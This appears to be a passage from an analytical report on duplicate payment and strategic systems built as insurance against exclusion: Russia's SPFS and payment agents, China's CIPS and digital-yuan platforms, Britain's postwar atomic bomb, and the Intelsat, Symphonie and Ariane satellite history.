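This explanation works best for trade in roubles. A foreign bank with a rouble account in Moscow needs only a way to send instructions, and SPFS provides one. TASS's *Share of ruble payments in foreign trade reaches record 60% in February* cites central bank data showing that roubles made up a record 60% of payments in Russia's foreign trade in February 2026. In the same data, the share in currencies of "unfriendly" countries had fallen to 13.1%. Much of the rest is probably in yuan, for which Russian banks can also use China's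 own network. But the central bank does not say how many of the rouble payments involved SPFS.

A currency is useful only if its recipient has something to spend it on. In May 2023 Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, complained that Russia had billions of rupees in Indian banks that it could not use. No messaging system could have fixed the underlying problem, which was that India bought far more from Russia than it sold to it. In its programme, the Bank of Russia concedes that new payment links depend on "the willingness of the parties".

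The other explanation is that oil, gas and workarounds mattered most. The first cut-off was partial because European countries still needed to pay for Russian energy. Energy prices were high, and Russia ended 2022 with a record current-account surplus of more than $200 billion. Exporters were taking in so much foreign currency that they could supply importers with it, if someone found a way to connect the two.

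Russian importers can pay foreign suppliers through payment agents, according to a Forbes article by Dara-Abasi Ita from October 2026, translated by RIA Novosti's sister site InoSMI. The importer signs a contract with an agent and pays it in roubles. The largest agent, A7, sells the importer a promissory note for the amount due, and a partner company abroad then pays the supplier in local currency. The note is settled inside Russia, so no bank transfer leaves the country through a correspondent bank. The partner needs a supply of foreign money, and Russian export earnings are the obvious source.

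No payment order crosses the border under this method, so it doesn't need SPFS to carry one. Its use has also grown quickly. The Russian bank Tochka told Forbes that agents handled less than 1% of its foreign-currency payments in 2024 and about 60% by April 2026. A7, which is backed by a state development corporation and by Promsvyazbank, one of the seven banks cut off from SWIFT in March 2022, claims to handle nearly a fifth of Russian companies' cross-border payments. These figures are unaudited and come from companies with products to sell, but it would be odd for banks to advertise their dependence on agents if SPFS met their needs.

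Fees have fallen as agents have competed. A7 put early fees at 10–20%, with no guarantee that the money would arrive, while Tochka now puts the average at 2% or less. Even at 2%, agents would collect $2 billion a year on every $100 billion of annual imports, about three times what Russia plans to spend each year on GLONASS.

In December 2023 the United States threatened sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Major Turkish and Chinese banks pulled back from Russia in the following months, even though SPFS was running normally and had members in China. bne IntelliNews judged the US measures among the most effective financial sanctions of the war. This suggests that messaging was not the main obstacle to paying Chinese suppliers, because a threat to the banks' dollar business should then have made much less difference.

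SPFS seems to have mattered a good deal inside Russia and much less for foreign trade. In the insurance rule, *s*, the share of the loss that a duplicate avoids, was close to 1 for domestic messaging and low for foreign trade. SPFS may still have been worth its price, which was probably small. The EU now appears to treat the workarounds as a separate problem, since its April 2026 list also bans dealings with agents that help route Russian payments around its sanctions.

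## CIPS: China's yuan payment system

China's Cross-border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) opened in October 2015. Unlike SPFS, which only carries messages, it also clears and settles payments in yuan. CNAS (2022), an American think tank, compares it to CHIPS, the New York clearing house through which banks settle large dollar payments. That comparison is more accurate than calling CIPS an alternative to SWIFT, as news reports such as Li's *China accelerates digital yuan push as 26 banks join new cross-border platform* (2026) usually do. CIPS has relied on SWIFT to carry many of its payment instructions.

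### One payment, with and without SWIFT

A bank can take part in CIPS directly or indirectly. A direct participant has an account in the system, while an indirect participant has none and pays through a direct one.

Suppose an importer in Lusaka owes 2 million yuan to a factory in Shenzhen. The importer's bank is an indirect participant and keeps yuan at a South African bank, which is a direct participant. The importer's bank sends the South African bank a SWIFT message asking it to pay the factory. The South African bank deducts 2 million yuan from the importer's bank's account and sends an instruction to CIPS. CIPS moves the money from the South African bank's CIPS account to the account of the factory's bank, which credits the factory.

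The South African bank needs enough yuan in its CIPS account before the transfer. According to GMT8 Press' *The People's Bank of China issues the "Rules for Cross-Border Payment System"* (2025), these accounts pay no interest, cannot be overdrawn and must be empty at the end of each day. A foreign bank therefore gets the yuan from another direct participant, which acts as its custodian.

This payment would still go through if the EU closed SWIFT to every Chinese bank, because the SWIFT message passes between two African banks and the South African bank can send its instruction over CIPS's own messaging system. But if the Lusaka bank kept its yuan at the Johannesburg branch of a Chinese bank, its SWIFT message would not arrive, and the two banks would have to find another way to communicate. In 2022 Russian banks were reportedly paying tens of thousands of yuan a month for secure phone lines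 to Chinese banks (Eichengreen, *Sanctions, SWIFT, and China’s Cross-Border Interbank Payments System*, 2022).

If Chinese banks were cut off from SWIFT, how much CIPS helped would depend partly on who its direct participants were. Eichengreen found that in 2022 they were mainly overseas branches of Chinese banks, which would lose access to SWIFT along with their parent banks. Each foreign bank that becomes a direct participant gives nearby banks a route into CIPS that would stay open under a ban on Chinese banks.

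CIPS cannot replace payments in other currencies. The People's Bank of China's *RMB Internationalization Report (2025)* puts the yuan's share of payments for China's goods trade at 28.1% in the first half of 2025. The rest were in dollars, euros and other currencies. If Chinese banks lost access to SWIFT and their dollar accounts, CIPS would help only where the foreign buyer or seller agreed to switch to yuan.

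### How much of the traffic still uses SWIFT

The usual figure for CIPS's dependence on SWIFT comes from Raymond Yeung and Khoon Goh, economists at the bank ANZ, who estimated in April 2022 that 80% of payments through CIPS used SWIFT messages. CIPS already had its own messaging system with room for more traffic, but many foreign banks had not installed the software to translate its messages. *China's mBridge CBDC Platform Settled $69bn in 18 Months, PBOC Official Says* (Kim, 2026) still gives "over 80%" without a source, probably repeating the 2022 estimate.

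The best recent evidence that payment messages have moved from SWIFT to CIPS is indirect. Steil, in *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions* (2026), reports that the yuan's share of payments on SWIFT had fallen since 2024 while yuan payments through CIPS had risen. The number of direct participants, the only institutions that can send CIPS messages, had grown from 139 to 193. Steil concludes that the volume of messages that moved was large.

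Some movement is likely, but this evidence can't show how much. A payment that settles in CIPS adds the same amount to its total whichever network carries the message. The number of direct participants is also a weak guide to traffic, because a new one may send very little. The Securities Times, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported in September 2026 that the Singapore bank DBS, one of the largest in Southeast Asia, had put about 24 billion yuan through its new direct link since April. CIPS as a whole settles that much in less than an hour of an average day. DBS's traffic was growing by more than 10% a month, so the link may matter more in a few years.

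The share of CIPS transactions that use SWIFT is probably below 80% by now, but there is no published measurement. FXC Intelligence, a payments research firm, wrote in mid-2026 that CIPS still relied on SWIFT for a large share of them.

### Spreading the yuan and preparing for sanctions

China's central bank announced its plan for CIPS in April 2012, a month after SWIFT disconnected the Iranian banks. The timing suggests a hedge against sanctions, but China needed a convenient way for foreigners to pay in yuan whether or not it feared them, because it had been promoting the currency abroad since 2009. In July of that year it let selected companies in five cities use yuan for foreign trade, and by 2011 companies anywhere in the country could do so. It also began signing swap agreements, which let foreign central banks borrow yuan in exchange for their own currencies.

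The design of CIPS also suggests that China's first aim was to promote the yuan. China built a settlement system that could use SWIFT messages, and SWIFT opened a unit in Beijing in 2019 to serve Chinese customers. A government worried mainly about losing SWIFT would have started by building its own messaging system, as Russia did.

Chinese officials have talked more about sanctions since 2022. In June 2025 Pan Gongsheng, the central bank's governor, warned in *A few observations on global financial governance* (2025) that states could easily politicise traditional payment systems and use them for sanctions. The economist Bert Hofman points out that an earlier governor, Zhou Xiaochuan, covered much the same ground in 2009 without that concern. Zhou Xiaochuan complained that the world depended too much on the dollar, which becomes scarce in a crisis. The central bank's 2025 report now lists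 a "self-reliant" cross-border payment system among its aims. Song Ke, an economist at Renmin University, said in *MNCs drive expansion of China's CIPS* (Zhou, 2026) that countries want independent payment systems for "security and substitutability".

Hofman was introducing an essay by Lian Ping, a former chief economist of the Bank of Communications, published in English in *Financial Security* (2025). Lian thinks China is "too big to exclude" from SWIFT, because it accounts for 14.6% of world trade and many SWIFT members would lose business. Lian also argues that a majority of SWIFT's 25-member board, which has 17 Europeans and two Americans, would have to approve an exclusion. The second argument is weak, because EU law can oblige SWIFT to remove banks whatever its board wants, as it did with Iranian and Russian banks. Lian accepts that a war over Taiwan could lead to exclusion, and expects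 the United States to begin with a few banks or companies rather than the whole country.

Chinese banks, however, keep using SWIFT while they have access to it. In Su's *SWIFT Can Complement China’s Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, APAC CEO Says* (2026), SWIFT's head for Asia and the Pacific calls the two systems complementary and notes that China's central bank has described SWIFT as a "global public good". SWIFT has a commercial reason to play down any rivalry, but the central bank's remark is consistent with the banks' behavior.

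CIPS therefore probably began mainly as a way to spread the yuan and also became a hedge against exclusion. It is easier to justify than a system that is useful only after a cut-off, because it saves some companies money on currency conversion even without one. Under the insurance rule, those savings would reduce the net yearly cost, *C*.

### Growth since 2015

| Date | Direct participants | Indirect participants |
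|---|---|---|
| Launch, October 2015 | 19 | 176 |
| Spring 2022 | 76 | about 1,300 |
| June 2025 | 176 | 1,514 |
| End of 2025 | 193 | 1,573 |
| August 2026 | 211 | 1,642 |

The August figures come from People's Daily Online, which also reports that about 5,300 banks in 192 countries and regions make payments through CIPS. Most of those banks are not members and only use a member's services. In early 2026, 35% of indirect participants were in mainland China, down from 43% six years earlier.

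Membership has grown more steadily than the value of payments. CIPS settled 175 trillion yuan in 2024, up 43% from the previous year, and 180.2 trillion yuan ($26.4 trillion) in 2025, up only 3%. Payments for goods made up at most about 7% of the 2024 total, because all of China's goods trade in yuan came to 12.4 trillion yuan that year. Much of the rest must be investment, currency trading and transfers between banks.

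### Iranian oil and the peak of March 2026

In March 2026 CIPS settled an average of 920.5 billion yuan a day, a record and 20% more than a year earlier. FXC Intelligence reports that observers linked the jump to the war that followed American attacks on Iran, because the fighting increased demand for yuan to pay for oil. By May the average had fallen to 674 billion, still 5% above May 2025.

Iran seems to have relied heavily on the yuan. According to Kim's summary of a June 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, Iran used Chinese payment channels for most of its oil sales to China. During the conflict, Iran also demanded yuan or cryptocurrency from ships for safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz. Although the US and EU had spent years shutting Iran out of dollar and euro payments, it could still sell oil to its largest customer. It is unclear from Kim's summary how much of the money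 went through CIPS rather than accounts at Chinese banks.

But these payments are much too small to explain the peak. CIPS settled about 153 billion yuan a day more in March 2026 than in March 2025. If Iran sold China 1.5 million barrels a day at $100 each, China would pay about 1 billion yuan a day. Even the 20 million barrels a day that normally pass through the Strait would cost only about 14 billion yuan at that price, less than a tenth of the increase. Investors moving money during the turmoil are a more likely cause. Ding Shuang, an economist at Standard Chartered, pointed to the yuan's stability at the time and to the growing number of banks using CIPS.

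Some of the fall after March was also seasonal. The year-on-year growth rates imply that daily value fell by 16% between March and May 2025, compared with 27% in the same period of 2026.

### Comparing CIPS with other systems

CIPS's total is not directly comparable with SWIFT's, though the Carnegie Endowment (2022) cited a figure of $140 trillion a year for SWIFT and gave CIPS's total for comparison. SWIFT's figure is the sum of the amounts named in its messages, in every currency, while CIPS's is the amount of yuan transferred. The two also overlap, since a CIPS payment with a SWIFT message is counted in both. A bank that joins CIPS has usually not left SWIFT, because CIPS payments can use SWIFT messages.

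CHIPS is a better comparison because it also clears and settles payments in one currency. It processed an average of $2.014 trillion a day in 2025, according to Payments Dive. CIPS processed about $105 billion a day, assuming 250 working days, so CHIPS was about 19 times as large, down from about 30 times in March 2022 at the exchange rate of the time. Eichengreen's figure of 40 times for March 2022 comes from a dollar conversion that looks too low.

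The yuan's place in the world depends on the measure:

| Measure | Date | Yuan's share | Dollar's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments on SWIFT | June 2026 | under 3% | 51% |
| Trade finance on SWIFT | June 2026 | 7.0% | 82.5% |
| Central banks' foreign reserves | latest IMF data in a 2026 study | 2.0% | 56.8% |

The figures for trade finance (loans and guarantees for imports and exports) come from Swift's *Global Currency Tracker* (2026). The reserve figures come from the Institute for International Monetary Affairs, a Japanese research body, which notes that the yuan's share of reserves peaked at 2.9% in 2021.

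SWIFT's data leave out payments whose messages travel only over CIPS, so they understate the yuan's share of all payments. This may be why China's central bank ranks the yuan third among payment currencies on what it calls a "full-scale basis", while SWIFT's *RMB Tracker* (2026) ranked it fifth in January 2026, with a 3.13% share. Data on central banks' reserves don't have this gap, and the yuan's share of reserves has fallen since 2021. CIPS greatly expanded its membership over the same period, so easier payments have not led central banks to hold a larger share of their reserves in yuan.

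### Why foreigners hold few yuan

Capital controls are a large part of the reason the yuan isn't used more outside China. China limits how much money people and companies can move across its border for investment. Banks in CIPS must check that each payment follows the rules, and some payments need approval beforehand. A foreign company that accepts yuan can easily spend them on Chinese goods, but it may have trouble investing them in China or taking the money out later. When Russia first moved away from dollars in its trade with China, it switched to euros, which it could use in more places.

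China could make the yuan more attractive by lifting its capital controls, but it would then find it harder to stop money from leaving in a crisis. Its leaders also regard preventing such outflows as a matter of security. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Learning Lessons From Russian Response to Financial War* lists capital controls among the protections that China is building against sanctions.

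Foreigners also need a source of yuan. In the first half of 2025, China received 4.3 trillion yuan from abroad for trade and other current payments, and paid out 4.0 trillion. Foreigners had to cover the 0.3 trillion difference with loans, investment or savings, and yuan deposits in the main markets outside China totaled only about 1.6 trillion. Russia had the opposite problem in India, where it held more rupees than it could use.

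Central banks can in principle relieve a shortage of yuan abroad through swap agreements. China had 32 of these in force in mid-2025, worth more than 4.5 trillion yuan, but foreign central banks were using only 81 billion, or under 2%. In February 2026 the People's Bank of China encouraged Chinese banks to lend more yuan to banks abroad, according to Xinhua's *China's central bank to support cross-border RMB interbank financing business* (2026). These loans help importers pay Chinese suppliers, but the borrowers will later need yuan to repay them.

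Trust also matters, because a bank that uses CIPS is less exposed to decisions in Washington and Brussels but more exposed to decisions in Beijing. Eichengreen notes that China's central bank, which supervises CIPS, can see payments in the system that foreign governments cannot. In Farrell and Newman's terms, China gains a small "panopticon", a way to monitor others' payments, and a "chokepoint", a way to cut off anyone who comes to depend on the yuan.

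The last obstacle is fear of American secondary sanctions. China's four largest state banks are direct participants in CHIPS and would lose a great deal if they were sanctioned. This helps explain why major Chinese banks reduced their business with Russia after the United States threatened such sanctions in December 2023, even though they had access to CIPS.

Joining CIPS is less risky for a bank than joining SPFS. Citi, an American bank, is reportedly a direct participant in CIPS, and in September 2026 the system gained its first foreign-owned direct participants from Turkey, where large banks had dropped Russia's Mir cards under American pressure. A bank can use CIPS for ordinary trade with China and refuse payments that might bring sanctions. But this also means that some members would be unwilling to use CIPS in a crisis.

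### The rules of February 2026

New rules for CIPS took effect on February 1, 2026. According to Xinhua's *China revises rules for cross-border RMB payment system* (2025), the central bank said CIPS had outgrown the old rules as its business and membership expanded. The most useful change for foreign banks is that they can now choose any qualified direct participant as the custodian that supplies their yuan. Previously, they needed a bank in mainland China. Ju Jiandong, an economist at Tsinghua University, expects this to make joining much easier. The number of direct participants rose from 193 to 211 in the following months, although some of the newcomers had begun the joining process earlier.

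The rules also allow two ways to settle payments, according to Coinlive. CIPS can move the full amount of each payment immediately, or add up the payments between banks and settle only the difference at set times. If one bank owes another 100 million yuan and is owed 90 million, it needs 100 million on hand under the first method and 10 million under the second. The lower requirement helps foreign banks because yuan are scarce outside China.

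Another provision lets CIPS link the two halves of a currency exchange, so that a bank selling yuan delivers them only if it receives the other currency. This protects the bank from losing its yuan if the other side fails halfway through. The foreign-currency payment must still settle in a system for that currency, so the provision would not get a sanctioned bank any dollars.

### mBridge and the digital yuan

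China is also trying payments that need neither SWIFT nor CIPS. In mBridge, a joint project with Hong Kong, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, central banks issue digital versions of their currencies on a shared ledger. A bank in Bangkok can pay one in Shanghai by sending it digital yuan directly. The transfer is both the payment instruction and the settlement, so the banks don't need a correspondent bank.

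mBridge began operating in June 2024 and had settled close to 500 billion yuan by the end of 2025, according to Mu Changchun of the Chinese central bank, whom Kim quotes. CIPS settles more than that on an average working day. The digital yuan made up about 95% of the value, so mBridge is so far mainly another channel for the yuan rather than a market in several currencies. It had 49 commercial banks, 21 of them foreign.

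The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, helped develop mBridge and was the project's main Western-backed partner until it left in 2024. Kim attributes its departure to worries about sanctions evasion, but the bank's general manager said at the time that politics had played no part and that the project was mature enough to continue without the bank.

In June 2026 China signed up 26 Chinese and foreign institutions for a second platform, Cross-border e-CNY Transfer Services (CBETS). Li reports that the People's Bank of China manages the platform, which runs around the clock and will operate alongside CIPS. Institutions in Brazil, Qatar and Thailand are among the first members. The Next Web's *China signs up 26 financial institutions for digital-yuan cross-border payments* reports that the digital yuan still settles only a tiny fraction of cross-border trade.

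Digital currency might make sanctions harder to apply. When a commercial bank makes a forbidden payment, the United States can punish that bank alone. Eichengreen points out that if China's central bank made the payment itself, other governments might have to sanction the central bank, for instance by freezing its reserves, a far more serious step. But customers reach both mBridge and CBETS through commercial banks, which the United States could still threaten. A company paid in digital yuan would also face the same capital controls as one paid through CIPS.

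## Two joint projects whose members built their own: the wartime atomic bomb and Intelsat

Most of the duplicates described so far came from states that used a system without helping to run it, but in two twentieth-century cases the builders were partners in the original project. Britain helped make the first atomic bombs, lost access to the work in 1946 and then built its own bomb. France and West Germany were part-owners of Intelsat, an international satellite network, when they began building communications satellites outside it.

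### How Britain's contribution lost its value

In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need only about a kilogram of the rare uranium isotope U-235. Physicists had previously assumed it would take tons, which nobody could have produced. The estimate was too low, but it made a bomb seem feasible, though expensive. The British government's MAUD committee agreed in the summer of 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and Churchill authorised a project to build one.

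*Crucial?* (Lee, 2022) describes how British scientists carried these findings to the United States, where official work on uranium was moving slowly. In October 1941 Roosevelt proposed that the two countries coordinate their efforts or even run them jointly. Churchill replied two months later without committing himself. By June 1942, when he asked for cooperation on equal terms, the Americans were ahead and no longer interested. John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, warned that Britain had to trade its knowledge before it became worthless. In early 1943 an American memorandum restricted British and Canadian scientists to areas where they could help the project.

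Cooperation resumed that August, and Britain sent about 30 scientists to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The whole American project employed around 125,000 people. Almost a third of the long-term British members led research groups, and Frisch ran the experiment that determined how much U-235 the uranium bomb needed. An American official history nevertheless called Britain's technical and engineering contribution "practically nil". Lee rejects that verdict but thinks the United States would have beaten Germany to the bomb without British help. If so, the Americans had little to lose by ending the partnership after the war.

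### Two secret promises

Roosevelt and Churchill restored cooperation in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), signed on August 19. Its preamble called duplicating plants on a large scale "an improvident use of war resources". The two governments promised not to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or passing on information about it.

The terms on information were less equal. Scientists working on the same problems would share their results fully, but Britain, which had agreed to leave the large plants to the Americans, got no firm right to learn how they worked. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would approve exchanges about the plants' design and operation case by case, and only if they helped finish the bomb sooner. Churchill also let the American president decide what industrial and commercial benefits Britain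 should have after the war.

The memorandum that Roosevelt and Churchill signed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park in September 1944 was much better for Britain. Under it, full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". But Roosevelt died in April 1945, and the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy. That July Churchill enclosed a photograph of the British copy with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

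### How the partnership ended

In November 1945 President Truman, the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and the Canadian prime minister signed a statement in favour of "full and effective cooperation". They soon disagreed about what it meant. According to Arneson's State Department memo, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Attlee argued that Britain had given up its domestic projects during the war and was now entitled to American help in restarting them. Truman replied that he had promised to share only basic science and would not have signed a commitment to help build plutonium plants.

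Britain's plans for a national programme, which it had begun as a hedge before the cut-off, worsened the dispute and gave the Americans another reason to stop sharing information. British scientists in Washington drew up a proposal for a research establishment at home in November 1944, while the joint project was still running. Attlee announced the establishment in October 1945, and ministers approved a plutonium reactor that December. When the Americans learned of the British reactors, they questioned whether to share information that would help build them in a country so exposed to attack.

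Congress settled the matter in August 1946 by passing the *Atomic Energy Act*, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. The Act prohibited exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It restricted all data on making weapons and fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also barred foreign governments from receiving any American fissile material.

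The Act exempted treaties approved by the Senate and agreements that Congress approved later. The Quebec and Hyde Park promises were neither, and very few members of Congress knew about them. Britain published the Quebec Agreement only in 1954, as a command paper listed in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943). That year, Churchill told the Commons that Senator McMahon had said there would have been no Act if the senators had seen the agreement. McMahon may just have been polite to a visiting prime minister, but Congress could easily override promises that most of its members didn't know about.

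Britain still had some leverage through uranium, which lasted longer than the leverage from its scientific ideas because the Americans needed new deliveries every year. Since July 1946 the two countries had split new ore equally, which left Britain with far more than it could use and the American plants short. Under new terms agreed in January 1948, the United States got most of the ore and Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas, though Arneson concedes that the Americans shared less than the British wanted. The deal also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its formal say over American use of the bomb.

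### The decision to build a British bomb

On January 8, 1947, a small committee of ministers met for the only time and approved work on a British bomb. The ministers responsible for public spending did not attend. *What's the Context?* (2022), by the British government's historians, says Britain felt it needed the programme even though it could not afford it. NATO was more than two years away, so Britain had no American guarantee against the Soviet Union, and Attlee worried that the United States might withdraw from Europe again.

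Pride was also a motive. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had come to an earlier meeting straight from an unpleasant conversation with his American counterpart. He told his colleagues that he didn't want any successor to be spoken to that way, and said of the bomb that "we've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it".

Under the insurance rule, Britain no longer had to guess *p*, the chance of a cut-off, because the cut-off had happened. It also had no substitute, since in 1947 no other country could or would supply an atomic bomb. By contrast, when Britain gave up on replacing Galileo's secure service in 2020, it still had the encrypted signals of GPS.

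### What it cost

Attlee's governments hid the cost of Britain's atomic bomb project from Parliament. The British Academy's chronology records that in December 1951, soon after Churchill returned to power, officials explained to him how the cost had been hidden. In October 1952 he told MPs that he had been astonished to find that well over £100 million had been spent without their knowledge (Hansard, 1952).

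Britain spent about £108 million on its atomic programme from 1946 to 1953, according to the accounts. The factories for uranium and plutonium cost £72 million, the research centre at Harwell £27 million and the weapons laboratory only £9.5 million. The total averages roughly £15 million a year, or 2–3% of what Britain spent on defence in 1948.

The wartime American project cost more than $2 billion, about £500 million at the exchange rate of the time, so Britain seems to have paid about a fifth as much for its duplicate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Americans, who built several kinds of plant at once because they were in a hurry and did not know which would work, whereas Britain initially concentrated on plutonium.

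The figure also covers little beyond the first test. Britain had only ten bombs in 1955, the year the air force received its first bomber able to carry them. A minister's answer in Hansard (1957) puts government spending on atomic energy at about £340 million for the five years to March 1958, excluding some secret sums. Some of this went on civil research, but yearly spending was more than four times that of the first programme.

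### How much the wartime knowledge helped

Britain's scientists came home knowing that implosion worked. Implosion uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. William Penney, one of the leading British scientists at Los Alamos, took charge of the British design. Because Britain knew that a plutonium bomb would work, it could build reactors to make plutonium, which were cheaper than a plant for separating U-235.

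The British had large gaps in their knowledge because the Americans had divided up the work so that most people saw only their own part. They had no experience of building large plutonium reactors and knew little about polonium, which the bomb needed to start its chain reaction. The American law did not end Britain's partnership with Canada, which helped to fill some of these gaps. A joint laboratory in Montreal had designed reactors and worked on separating plutonium. Gowing's official history (1974), in *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme*, also covers the plutonium that Britain received from a Canadian reactor.

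Britain exploded its first bomb on October 3, 1952, inside a frigate moored off north-west Australia. Nearly seven years had passed since ministers approved the first reactor. The Americans took less than three years from the start of their full-scale effort in 1942, and the Soviet Union, helped by spies, took four years from the end of the war.

The pace of Britain's programme depended on how fast it could build factories, not on knowledge of the design. Penney's team had to wait until late 1951 for enough British plutonium to work on the core, and tested the bomb less than a year later. The wartime work probably saved Britain more money than time, by showing it which methods to leave out. Expelling Britain slowed its programme but could not have stopped it, because the scientists had taken what they knew home.

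### Whether the bomb won Britain's readmission

Churchill told MPs after the test that he expected a much closer exchange of information with the Americans. Five days later, in another debate (Hansard, 1952), he admitted that the McMahon Act still prevented full cooperation. Arthur Henderson, a Labour MP, complained that both countries were wasting millions on duplicate research, and Churchill did not disagree. On November 1 the United States tested a hydrogen device about 400 times as powerful as the British bomb, which made Britain a less valuable partner again.

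The US Congress loosened the law in stages. *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed some restricted data to go to other countries, a year before Britain's first test. A broader amendment in 1954 led to an agreement with Britain in 1955. The two countries resumed exchanging weapon designs only under the Mutual Defence Agreement of July 1958, which they extended in 1959 to cover materials and parts.

Lee argues that Britain's strategy of building up its strength independently eventually worked. The best evidence is a condition that Congress wrote into U.S. law in 1958, now in *42 U.S.C. § 2164*. The president may share weapon designs with an ally only if that ally has already made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Britain was the only ally that met the condition at the time, so it could not have been readmitted without a bomb of its own.

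But a bomb alone was not enough, since Britain had had one for more than five years by then. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, many Americans became keener to pool research with allies. Britain was also testing larger weapons. *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, argues that none of Britain's four tests in 1957 was of a true hydrogen bomb, and that Britain partly meant them to impress Washington. Later histories count the November test as a true hydrogen bomb. Either way, the Americans had little left to gain by refusing to share, since refusing could not keep Britain from becoming a nuclear power.

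Britain had built its bomb partly to be able to do without the Americans, but it then used the bomb to get their help, and readmission made its programme less independent. Britain carried out 24 nuclear tests in Nevada between 1962 and 1991, and from the late 1960s its submarines carried American-built missiles.

### Intelsat and its largest owner

A group of mostly Western governments set up Intelsat in August 1964 to own a single worldwide network of communications satellites. Its first satellite, Early Bird, was launched in April 1965 and could carry 240 telephone calls or one television channel. Unlike the wartime bomb project, Intelsat let its members keep their own satellites, which is one reason it now appears as a model in a proposal for a joint AI project.

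Intelsat's members paid for the network in proportion to their expected use of it, and their votes depended on their shares. The American member, a private company called Comsat that Congress had created for the purpose, began with a 61% share. The Western Europeans together had about 30%. Important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, so Comsat could block any decision and needed only a few partners to pass its own proposals. It also managed the network, and American firms built the satellites and the rockets.

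France objected to this arrangement and, according to a French account (AAAR, 2014), tried to counter American dominance by encouraging regional networks. The members had always regarded the 1964 terms as temporary, and in 1971 they signed a permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973. It capped any member's vote at 40% and moved management from Comsat to an international staff over several years.

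### Article XIV

The permanent agreement also set rules for members who wanted separate satellites. The text in DIPublico's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* treats them differently according to their purpose:

| Purpose of the satellites | Whom the member had to consult | What Intelsat examined |
|---|---|---|
| Public telephone and similar services within one country | Board of Governors | Whether frequencies and orbits would clash with Intelsat's |
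| The same services between countries | Assembly of all member governments | Frequencies and orbits, "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, and whether members could still have direct links through it |
| Specialised uses, such as weather observation | Assembly of all member governments | Frequencies and orbits |
| National security only | Nobody | Nothing |

A member had to consult Intelsat before setting up or using separate satellites, and Intelsat had six months to respond. Its response was only a recommendation, which the member could legally ignore.

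The agreement did not define "significant economic harm", but the concern behind it was reasonable. Suppose Intelsat had to recover $100 million a year from 100,000 telephone circuits, or $1,000 each. If a rival took 10,000 of them and Intelsat's costs stayed the same, the price of each remaining circuit would rise to $1,111, and more users would want to leave. Intelsat also charged the same rates on busy and quiet routes, so a rival could take the profitable traffic across the Atlantic and leave Intelsat with the links to small, poor countries.

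### Symphonie and the American rockets

France and West Germany had agreed in 1967 to jointly build two communications satellites called Symphonie. Each could relay two television channels or several hundred telephone channels. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* lists several motives, including prestige, with the wish to catch up with American aerospace technology as a primary one. The partners do not seem to have been reacting to a threat of exclusion from Intelsat.

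They planned to launch Symphonie on Europa II, a rocket from the joint European programme ELDO. The rocket failed on its only flight, in November 1971, and the governments later cancelled it. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* notes that work on the satellites continued, but the satellites now needed an American rocket.

American officials knew that this gave them power over separate systems. A declassified memo in the National Archives discusses a Canadian request to launch a domestic satellite. It warns that if the Europeans, particularly the French, thought the satellite would be wholly independent of Intelsat, the United States would have "no way to deny them launch assistance" for a regional system. The memo therefore called for Canada to coordinate its plans with Intelsat. In 1972 President Nixon announced a general policy of launching satellites for other countries, but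 launches for international communications normally required a favourable finding from Intelsat.

The United States launched the two Symphonie satellites in December 1974 and August 1975, on the condition that France and West Germany use them for experiments and not sell commercial services. Intelsat could only make recommendations, but a country had to take them much more seriously if it needed an American rocket, which was the chokepoint in Farrell and Newman's terms.

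European ministers had already agreed in July 1973 to develop a new rocket, Ariane, with France paying more than 60% of the cost. French accounts often trace Ariane to the American terms for Symphonie. The dispute probably helped to persuade governments that doubted whether Europe needed another expensive rocket. The Americans had been tying launches to Intelsat's approval in talks with Europe since about 1970, and the terms gave Ariane's supporters a very good example of the risk of relying on American launches. The dispute probably did not give France the idea, because European governments had been working on a joint rocket since the early 1960s and needed a replacement for Europa II anyway.

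Ariane first flew in December 1979, and Intelsat soon became a customer. In a 2007 launch announcement, Arianespace, which sells Ariane flights, said it had carried 38 Intelsat satellites since 1983. European rockets had put more than 60% of Intelsat's working satellites into orbit. Ariane could earn money from foreign customers, which is harder for a navigation system whose signal is free.

### Regional networks and private rivals

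With Ariane available, separate systems no longer depended on American permission:

| System | Owners | First launch | Rocket | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symphonie | France and West Germany | December 1974 | American Delta | Experiments only |
| Eutelsat | European telephone authorities | June 1983 | Ariane | Consultation with Intelsat |
| Arabsat | Arab League states | February 1985 | Ariane | Consultation with Intelsat |
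| PanAmSat | A private American company | June 1988 | Ariane | Consultation with Intelsat; at first, limits on telephone traffic |

According to ESA's history of its telecommunications programme, from which Eutelsat grew, European governments approved the programme in principle in December 1971, after five years of studies. Seventeen countries set up Eutelsat in 1977, a year after the Arab states founded Arabsat. By 1985 the Americans were willing to help, and a US Space Shuttle launched the second Arabsat satellite.

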